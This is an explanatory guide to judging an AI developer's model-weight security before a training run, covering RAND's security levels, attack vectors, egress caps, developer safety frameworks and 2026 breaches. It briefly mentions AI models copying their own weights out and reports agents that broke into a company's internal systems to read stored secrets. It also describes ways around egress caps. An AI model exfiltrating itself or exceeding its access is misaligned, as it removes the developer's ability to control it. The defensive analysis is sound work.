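# Assessing an AI developer's weight security before a training run begins

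## What a reviewer must judge before training starts

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers show the model examples and repeatedly adjust these numbers. When training stops, the weights hold everything the run produced. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on requiring government approval for the most advanced AI, describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file and treats having that file as equivalent to having trained the model. A large training run therefore creates something worth stealing, and whoever reviews the developer's security beforehand (a government body, an outside auditor, an inspector) has to judge whether the weights will be protected well enough.

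### Weights, checkpoints and copies

The largest training runs last weeks or months, and hardware fails along the way, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from halfway through is already a working model, though weaker than the one the developer hopes to end up with.

The checkpoint at the end of pre-training deserves particular attention. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. This stage takes the most computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The developer then refines the model in post-training and teaches it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who takes the checkpoint between the two stages therefore gets the result of the stage that used the most computing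 power, and has few refusals to remove.

Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer can't undo the theft by getting a file back. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once copies are out, nobody can recall them all. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops casual users, but people who have saved it locally still have it. A thief would presumably never upload the weights to such a site, so there would be nothing for it to remove.

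Most of a developer's safeguards also stay behind when its weights are stolen. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, block some requests with separate filtering programs, close accounts, and send a fix to every user at once. These safeguards run on the company's own servers. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with them, but a thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* described this as cheap in 2024. A developer who plans to release weights openly can filter dangerous material out of the training data and test how the model behaves after someone tampers with it. A model meant to stay on the company's servers, by contrast, may have had no such preparation, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could have none of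 these mitigations.

A reviewer must also judge how much a stolen copy of the model would be worth. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who say that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this will stay true. If training stops growing at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, and developers improve their systems by using 100 times more computing power each time the model answers, a thief would save only the price of a GPT-4-sized training run, which falls by a factor of about four every year. Running the model on the scale of a commercial service would then cost far more than the theft had saved.

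The argument holds if its supposition is true, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that putting more computing power into training was still improving models. A thief with a narrow aim, such as breaking into one particular network, also doesn't need to run the model on a commercial scale. Someone else may also end up paying the thief's running costs. Google's incident responders have seen gangs hijack companies' access to AI models and run up more than $100,000 of charges in a day on the victim's account (summarised in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Those gangs used models that someone else was hosting, so the parallel with a stolen model is loose. Overall, running costs make a stolen model less attractive only to some thieves.

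Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights from a developer's systems. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, and a model copying its own weights to another server. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, which now includes AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a company's systems by themselves. The possibility is more plausible than it was in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own internal systems in 2026 and could read 956 stored secrets.

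### Why the review comes before the run

If a reviewer first examines security when the model is finished and finds it too weak, successive checkpoints of the weights will already have been exposed for months. The developer can fix the security, but that won't recover a copy already stolen. A review tied to the model's public release has the same defect. *Certified Safe* points out that thieves can take a model before it is deployed, and favours approval before training partly for that reason.

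Security also takes time to put in place. Bengio and colleagues distinguish improvements that a coordinated effort could make fairly quickly from measures that "would likely take years", such as securing hardware supply chains and the facilities themselves. A developer that discovers halfway through a run that it needs a different building, or chips with a better-documented origin, can't get them before the run ends. In 2024, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* urged every leading developer to harden its systems before models with seriously dangerous abilities arrived.

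Refusing approval is also easier before training, when less money is at stake. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A reviewer who says no before the run is asking the developer to wait, which is already expensive because the chips may stand idle. After the run, the reviewer would have to ask the developer to lock away or delete a finished product that customers are waiting for, and few reviewers would insist on that.

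An early review can be wrong because nobody knows before a run exactly what the model will be able to do, and some of the security under review will exist only as a plan. A reviewer can therefore be too strict with a model that turns out to be harmless, or approve a plan that the developer never carries out. These are good reasons to check again during the run, but not to wait until the end, because a reviewer who waits learns what the model can do only after its weights have been at risk.

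### The judgement and its possible outcomes

The reviewer compares the protection that the model's expected capability calls for with the protection that will be in place while the weights exist. Both can be rated on RAND's five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

A developer's security posture is the protection "in force", meaning in place and in use. Its policy documents may describe something better. "While the weights exist" covers the period from the first checkpoint worth stealing until the developer deletes the last copy, which may be long after it stops selling the model. Every copy matters, because a sensible thief would target a backup on an ordinary server rather than a heavily protected main cluster.

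The required protection can also rise during the run, because early checkpoints are weak and the model becomes more capable as it trains. A developer may therefore not need every protective measure on the first day, provided that each one works before the model is capable enough to need it.

The reviewer can approve the run if the evidence shows that the protection will suffice throughout. If there is a gap that the developer can close in time, the reviewer can approve with conditions, such as a hold point, which is a stage that the run may not pass until the developer has met a stated security condition. The reviewer should refuse if the developer cannot close the gap in time, or if the evidence is too thin to tell how large the gap is. A refused developer can fix the problem and apply again, which is much easier than recovering stolen weights.

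The evidence for this comes in several forms that are easy to confuse. An attestation is the developer's signed statement that it meets a requirement. A certification is a third party's finding that an organisation meets a published standard within a stated scope. In an audit, an independent party chooses what to examine and sees non-public evidence. A technical test is an authorised attempt to defeat the controls. One example is a penetration test, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, produced by hardware, of what a machine is running, and despite its name it involves no signed statement by a manager.

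### The public record of theft

A developer might reasonably object that nobody seems to have stolen a frontier model yet. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, though they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

Their statement may no longer be literally true. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. On 9 November it confirmed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two reports in Chinese, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), describe the models more exactly as incomplete or unfinished model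 weights.

None of these reports connects the breach with a frontier developer's weights. "Incomplete" could mean a half-trained model or part of a file, and unauthorised access to a file doesn't prove that the intruder kept a usable copy. The Fireworks case therefore doesn't contradict the narrower claim that no theft of a frontier developer's weights has been publicly confirmed.

The case is more useful as evidence about detection. Fireworks noticed the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October. It said in its first disclosure, 林 reports, that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. 杨 dates that disclosure to 9 October, so a month passed before Fireworks told the public otherwise. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, heard of the incident only on 2 November and learned four days later that intruders might have reached its customers' data,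 Greig reports. These delays occurred even though Fireworks knew it had an intruder, was looking for the damage and had hired outside investigators, and even though the intruders were criminals after money rather than a patient intelligence service.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a developer's weights are secure. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer learns of a theft only if its monitoring catches it. The developers with the worst protection may well have the worst monitoring too, which would make thefts from them both more likely and harder to detect. A spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovered it might not want to announce it.

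A year with no known theft is weak evidence of good security, as an example with invented numbers shows. A well-defended developer has a 1% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the public hears of half of such thefts. A badly defended developer has a 20% chance, but its logs are poor and the public hears of only one theft in ten. The probability of a year with no known theft is then 99.5% for the good developer and 98% for the bad one. A reviewer who began the year thinking a developer equally likely to be either would end it 50.4% confident that it was the good one. Even if the public heard of every theft, that figure would rise only to about 55%.

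The past record of thefts is also a poor guide to future risk because attackers had less to gain from the weaker models of a few years ago. Some competitors may also have had an easier option than theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, train their own models on the answers that American models give, which requires no access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a lack of reported thefts does not refute it.

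Better information would have to come from the developers. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of how they guard against such theft. In the letters, which Alper described for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna warned that a Chinese theft could erase the American lead in AI with a click.

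Asking developers about attempted thefts is more useful than asking about successful ones. A developer that can list the attacks it caught, with dates and methods, has shown that its monitoring works to some degree, whereas one that reports none may not have been attacked or may have missed the attacks. The answers would still be the companies' own statements and could cover only what they noticed. When Reuters reported on the letters, none of the five companies had immediately responded to its request for comment.

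## Security levels and what each one requires

The attacks a developer has caught give a reviewer some evidence about its monitoring, but they don't show which attackers the developer could stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for judging that. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists from national security agencies. They sorted attackers by resources, listed the ways of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and worked out what protection would stop each class of attacker.

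### Attackers and attack vectors

The scale has five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, distinguished by the people, skill, time, money and existing access available to a single operation. An OC1 operation has roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. An OC5 operation has roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, uses the same definitions. Because the scale rates operations and not organisations, the same intelligence agency can count as OC4 on an ordinary operation and OC5 on one of its few highest priorities.

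OC3 covers criminal syndicates as well as insiders, who may have little money or hacking skill but already have access. RAND groups them together because robust protection against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap.

An attack vector is a technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. Most are known to have been used in real attacks. RAND included a few others because several experts reported cases that never became public, or because most of those who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge.

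Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

The experts then helped RAND score each vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Where an attack consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the defence was in place.

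A score for one operation understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation has a 5% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 attempts. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, though presumably not all against one company.

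The scores largely determine which security level first requires each protective measure. A measure starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, a developer needs the countermeasure from SL4 upwards. Eight of the 38 vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND also adjusted the levels by judgement, partly so that the failure of one control wouldn't by itself expose the weights.

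These estimates date from 2024 and may already be too low. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that AI makes attacks cheaper and speeds up the exploitation of unknown flaws. RAND's scale measures attackers by headcount and budget, so it may understate what an attacker with capable AI agents can do. A reviewer who uses the 2024 scores should probably assume that the weaker attackers have become more capable since then.

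### The five levels

Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the operational capacity with the same number. RAND gives each level a benchmark system, a list of the minimum measures experts would expect. The lists are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also needs everything from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
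| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access controls and an access log for sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices; encryption keys in a key management system; mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider threat programme; ongoing penetration testing |
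| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; trial attempts to exfiltrate weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; hardware built in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

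Confidential computing, one of the SL4 measures, processes data inside a protected part of the hardware, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it.

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

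SL3 is a major step up from SL2. SL2 does not address insider threats at all, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 on, the developer must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access or knowledge, and must have two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

A developer's security level is roughly the level of its weakest route to the weights, because a thief needs only one way in. Excellent network security doesn't stop a thief from bribing an engineer or entering an unguarded server room, so a reviewer can't average the developer's results across the nine categories of attack.

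The experts RAND consulted agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed only over details of SL3. On the higher levels, some said the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to perhaps a few dozen people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. A finding that a developer has reached SL2 therefore deserves more confidence than one that it has reached SL4, even if the evidence for the individual controls is equally good.

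### From levels to checkable lists

The 2024 benchmarks are too coarse to check. "Insider threat program" is a single line in the SL3 list, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a developer has one. RAND presented the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Work published in 2026 comes closer to a checklist that a reviewer could use.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for SL3, adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A developer well short of SL3 therefore can't reach it before a run that starts next month.

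The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry non-profit founded in March 2025, has started work on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft controls for the things a developer must plan years ahead, such as facilities, hardware and a vetted workforce. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The web edition, updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families. That is far fewer than 262 because the draft covers only what takes longest and adds to existing high-security baselines instead of repeating them, so a developer that met only those 43 would still be far from SL5.

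Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, is at an earlier stage. It analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to other work. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own.

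A reviewer needs to know what would count as proof that each item on these lists is in place. One example is the rule that nobody may copy the weights without a second person's approval. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes multi-party authorisation for sensitive operations, and SP 800-53 has a matching control, AC-3(2), under which two authorised people must approve certain commands. A written policy proves only that the developer has considered the rule. The live configuration of the access system would be better evidence, together with a log of recent exports that lists two different approvers for each. Better still, the reviewer could watch one employee with full permissions try to copy a dummy file, and see whether the system blocks the attempt. The reviewer should also ask who can change the rule, because an administrator who can disable it without approval could then copy the weights.

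AC-3(2) in SP 800-53 leaves each organisation to define which commands need two approvals. A developer that lists only the deletion of weights would satisfy the control as written, but any one engineer with access could still copy them. Thiergart and colleagues steer developers towards including operations on protected models and their encryption keys, but leave the final list to the developer. Many SP 800-53 controls have blanks like this, and a reviewer learns very little from ticking off a control without reading how the developer filled in the blank.

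Logging is a good example for the NIST draft. Guo and Tomlinson recommend using each model's access and version history to detect anomalies. They also point out that audits traditionally capture a system at one moment, but an AI data centre changes constantly, so it needs automatic logging wherever anything touches the data. To test such a log before a large run, a reviewer could pick a checkpoint from an earlier, smaller run and trace it from creation to deletion. Every copy now in storage should have a log entry. A copy without one is a serious finding because it means someone can copy weights without being detected.

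Few other reviews are likely to include this test. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. A developer could therefore hold several respectable certificates even if no one had ever traced a checkpoint.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues place every system that touches the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network, and use hardware to limit how much data can leave it. A reviewer can calculate the effect of this limit. They build on an SP 800-53 control, SC-7(10), which also calls for regular exfiltration tests. The evidence would be a diagram of every connection out of the enclave, an inspection to confirm the diagram is complete, and a test in which someone tries to send a large dummy file out at full speed and measures how much arrives.

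### How long a theft takes under an egress cap

Egress is data leaving a network. A cap on egress slows the theft of weights without blocking most legitimate transfers, because a frontier model's weights are very large and most of what legitimately has to leave is small. A theft takes at least as many days as the file size divided by the daily cap. A 2 TB (2,000 GB) weight file would take at least 200 days to leave under a cap of 10 GB a day, but could leave in two days under a cap of 1 TB a day.

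Transferring 10 GB a day takes a steady 0.9 megabits per second, and 1 TB a day takes about 93 megabits per second, which many home broadband connections exceed. A developer could truthfully report that it has a hardware-enforced egress cap even if the cap is so high that it provides almost no protection, so a reviewer has to ask how high the cap is.

Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer would notice. The delay in the Fireworks case was about a month, and 200 days is comfortable by comparison. But RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the patient intruders who often work for states, go undiscovered for years. Making a 2 TB file take five years to steal would require a cap of about 1.1 GB a day.

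The arithmetic assumes one channel, no compression and no physical removal, and all of these assumptions can fail:

- Twenty connections with a cap of 10 GB each would let the file out in ten days. The cap has to apply to the total.
- A thief inside the enclave could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, at some cost to the model's quality. Halving the size halves the time to 100 days.
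- A 2 TB file fits on a portable drive, and no network limit affects what someone carries out of the building.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were incredibly useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate use. The answer probably depends largely on what the model is for. At about six bytes a word, 10 GB is roughly 1.7 billion words of plain text, which is ample for a research team but only 17 words each for 100 million chatbot users.

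Training should be one of the easier stages at which to cap data transfers, since a model in training has no customers. A run spread over several sites is harder to cap because its computers constantly exchange updates. The SL5 draft places each enclave in a single facility and requires any transfer above the cap to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible. Yet developers have good reasons to train that way, and Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can work on one model. A reviewer should ask early whether the run will span several sites, because that may rule out a tight cap.

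Nobody has settled what the cap should be, and Thiergart and colleagues list it among their open questions. They say a developer needs other controls if the model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

### What weight security leaves out

A cap of 10 GB a day won't stop someone from taking algorithmic insights, which is Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

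Insights lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "size defense". The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its writers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Insights therefore have a separate scale of security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, defined against the same five classes of attacker. The scale is based on 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including reading over someone's shoulder, coaxing a researcher in conversation, and leaks from former employees. The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person knows only the part they need. At ISL4 and ISL5 this can extend to restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

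A developer may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. But weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so protecting the insights also requires protecting the weights adequately.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, which they can then apply to every model they train afterwards. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the weights if they mainly fear that a criminal group will misuse this particular model. If they fear that a rival state will catch up, they have to ask about both kinds of theft, because RAND's original scale covers only the theft of weights.

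RAND's levels also cover only theft, not tampering with the model or shutting it down. Thiergart and colleagues include both, but their first draft has no measures specific to a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out. They expect the defences against state attackers to cover much of that threat and plan to address it more directly in later versions.

### Two objections to the levels

The levels can seem to measure compliance with policy rather than resistance to attack, because a developer could meet all 262 requirements and a competent criminal group could still steal its weights.

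RAND defines each security level by the attacker it stops. The benchmarks for each level are only an estimate of what stopping that attacker takes, so a developer that met every SL3 benchmark but would still lose its weights to an ordinary criminal gang would not be at SL3. RAND recommends using the benchmarks to identify developers whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect, which makes them better grounds for failing a developer than for passing one.

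The lists also include tests, which a developer can't satisfy by writing a document. At SL3, a developer needs an elite, well-funded external red team with access to the system's design and code. At SL4, it has to try to exfiltrate its own weights, both automatically and manually. A reviewer can ask what the attackers tried and how far they got.

Break-in tests provide weaker evidence at higher security levels. No developer can hire 1,000 experts for several years to find out whether it is at SL5, and a smaller team's failure to break in doesn't show that a team of that size would also fail. At SL5, a reviewer has to rely more on mechanisms whose limits can be calculated, such as an egress cap, and accept more uncertainty.

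Another fair complaint is that nobody certifies the levels. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably does not, because the person who signs works for the company that wants to start the run.

A reviewer can still use the scale without a certificate, but a developer's claim to be at SL3 is then an attestation, and someone has to examine the evidence behind it. Much of the groundwork exists. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's ordinary baselines for cloud services. The newer SL3 and SL5 lists both build on SP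 800-53, which high-security organisations already use, so assessors with relevant experience shouldn't be hard to find. RAND has also studied how compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, with AI developers in mind.

Until AI has a regime of that kind, a developer that claims to be at SL3 could mean that it meets either the short 2024 benchmark or the 262 controls of 2026. The reviewer should find out which one the developer means, who checked the claim, and when.

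## Matching the security level to the expected capability

Whether SL3 is enough for a developer depends on what its model is expected to be able to do. A model that can only write poetry has little need for protection from criminal syndicates, while one that can do the work of a weapons scientist may need protection from states. Leading developers publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and state what protection each one requires. A reviewer can reasonably start with the developer's own framework, since the developer has little reason to object to a standard it wrote.

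### What the developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing "ASL-3" protections. (ASL, short for AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3.) Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose help a team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. For its own models with that capability, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

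Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that automate research. It considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. By then, the industry should be able to stop even malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development.

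The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For one with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

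The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs each threshold with a level on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves little if others leave similar models exposed.

| Developer | What the model can do | Security this triggers | Firm or an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Firm |
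| Anthropic | Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 across the industry | ASL-3 firm; SL4 an aim |
| Anthropic | Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Security research and full logging; roughly SL4 across the industry | Plan for itself; SL4 an aim |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | Security controls | Firm, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
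| OpenAI | Critical capability | Safeguards during development as well | Firm, but without specified measures in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Roughly SL2 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerate AI development | Roughly SL3 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation |

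"Firm" here means only that the developer has said it will do something regardless of what its competitors do, and it can still rewrite the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

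Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a model past the research threshold, lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description roughly fits the SL4 recommendations.

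On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and a document from the previous day in which Anthropic said its newest released model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and the forecast is the one that matters for a future run. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such a run but hasn't promised to reach it. Its promise to delay probably doesn't apply either, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

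### Planning for the upper end of the forecast

If a reviewer chooses the security level for the model's most likely capability, the weights are underprotected whenever the model turns out more capable than expected.

Developers have trouble measuring the capabilities of even the models they already have. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

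METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, later examined non-public data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. Informed people can disagree even about existing models, so a forecast made before training should have a wide margin of error.

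A model can also become more capable after the developer tests it. Fine-tuning can teach it new skills, and tools let it run code, search the web or divide a long job among several copies of itself. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore called for a new assessment after six months of such improvements, even without a much larger training run. A thief can make the same improvements, including with techniques published after the theft.

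How long stolen weights stay useful depends on who has them. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a Chinese competitor might outgrow a stolen model in about a year. A group trying to make a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough and doesn't refuse, so a stolen copy could serve it for years, until someone openly releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards.

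An example with invented numbers shows when planning for a less likely outcome is worth the cost. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will cross a weapons threshold. Thieves have a 10% chance of stealing it under the current security and a 2% chance under stronger security. The stronger security therefore cuts the chance of losing a dangerous model from 2% to 0.4%. If one such theft in 100 leads to a catastrophe, a $100 million delay to strengthen security is worthwhile when the catastrophe would cost more than $625 billion. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19, which cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

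If the chance of crossing the threshold is only 2%, the break-even figure rises to $6.25 trillion and the case for delay becomes much weaker. The upper end of the forecast might therefore sensibly be a capability that the model has no more than a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If it were the worst outcome anyone can imagine, every run would need SL5.

### The lead-time test

The protection also has to be ready in time. Let t_c be the number of months into the run when the first dangerous checkpoint is likely to appear, t_h the number of months the developer needs to reach the required security level, and m a safety margin. Training can start at once only if:

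t_h ≤ t_c − m

Otherwise, the developer has to delay the start by t_h + m − t_c months.

If the first dangerous checkpoint is likely to come three months into the run, a developer that needs the six to 12 months RAND gives for reaching SL3 has to delay the start of the run by three to nine months. A one-month margin raises the delay to four to 10 months.

The reviewer can roughly estimate t_c from an earlier model. Suppose the previous model fell just short of a threshold, and a new six-month run will use twice as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). At a steady pace, the new run will have used as much as the old one after three months. A half-trained model is usually somewhat weaker than a finished one trained with the same compute, but a thief could finish the training. So t_c should mark the first checkpoint that a thief could make dangerous, which may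 come before any checkpoint that looks dangerous in the developer's tests.

For t_h, the reviewer should ask for a dated plan listing every missing control. RAND's six to 12 months is a design target, not a record of how long developers have taken, and a developer with most of the controls in place should need less. Both t_c and t_h are uncertain, and their errors can add up. If t_c could be anywhere from two to five months and t_h from six to 12, the necessary delay is between one and ten months, before adding any margin. A cautious reviewer would use the earliest date for the model and the latest date for the security.

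Instead of delaying the start, the developer could set a hold point. With t_c at three months and a one-month margin, the developer would train for two months, stop, and resume when SL3 was in place, four to ten months later. The run would finish on the same date as with a delayed start.

A hold point lets the developer see from two months of training how quickly the model is improving. But the partly trained model sits on inadequately protected servers during the wait, and the developer has a strong incentive to argue that its security is close enough to SL3 to continue. A hold point makes sense if the developer is a few weeks short of SL3 or the forecast is very uncertain. If the developer is many months short, it should start training later.

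### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra after it had already built the model. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

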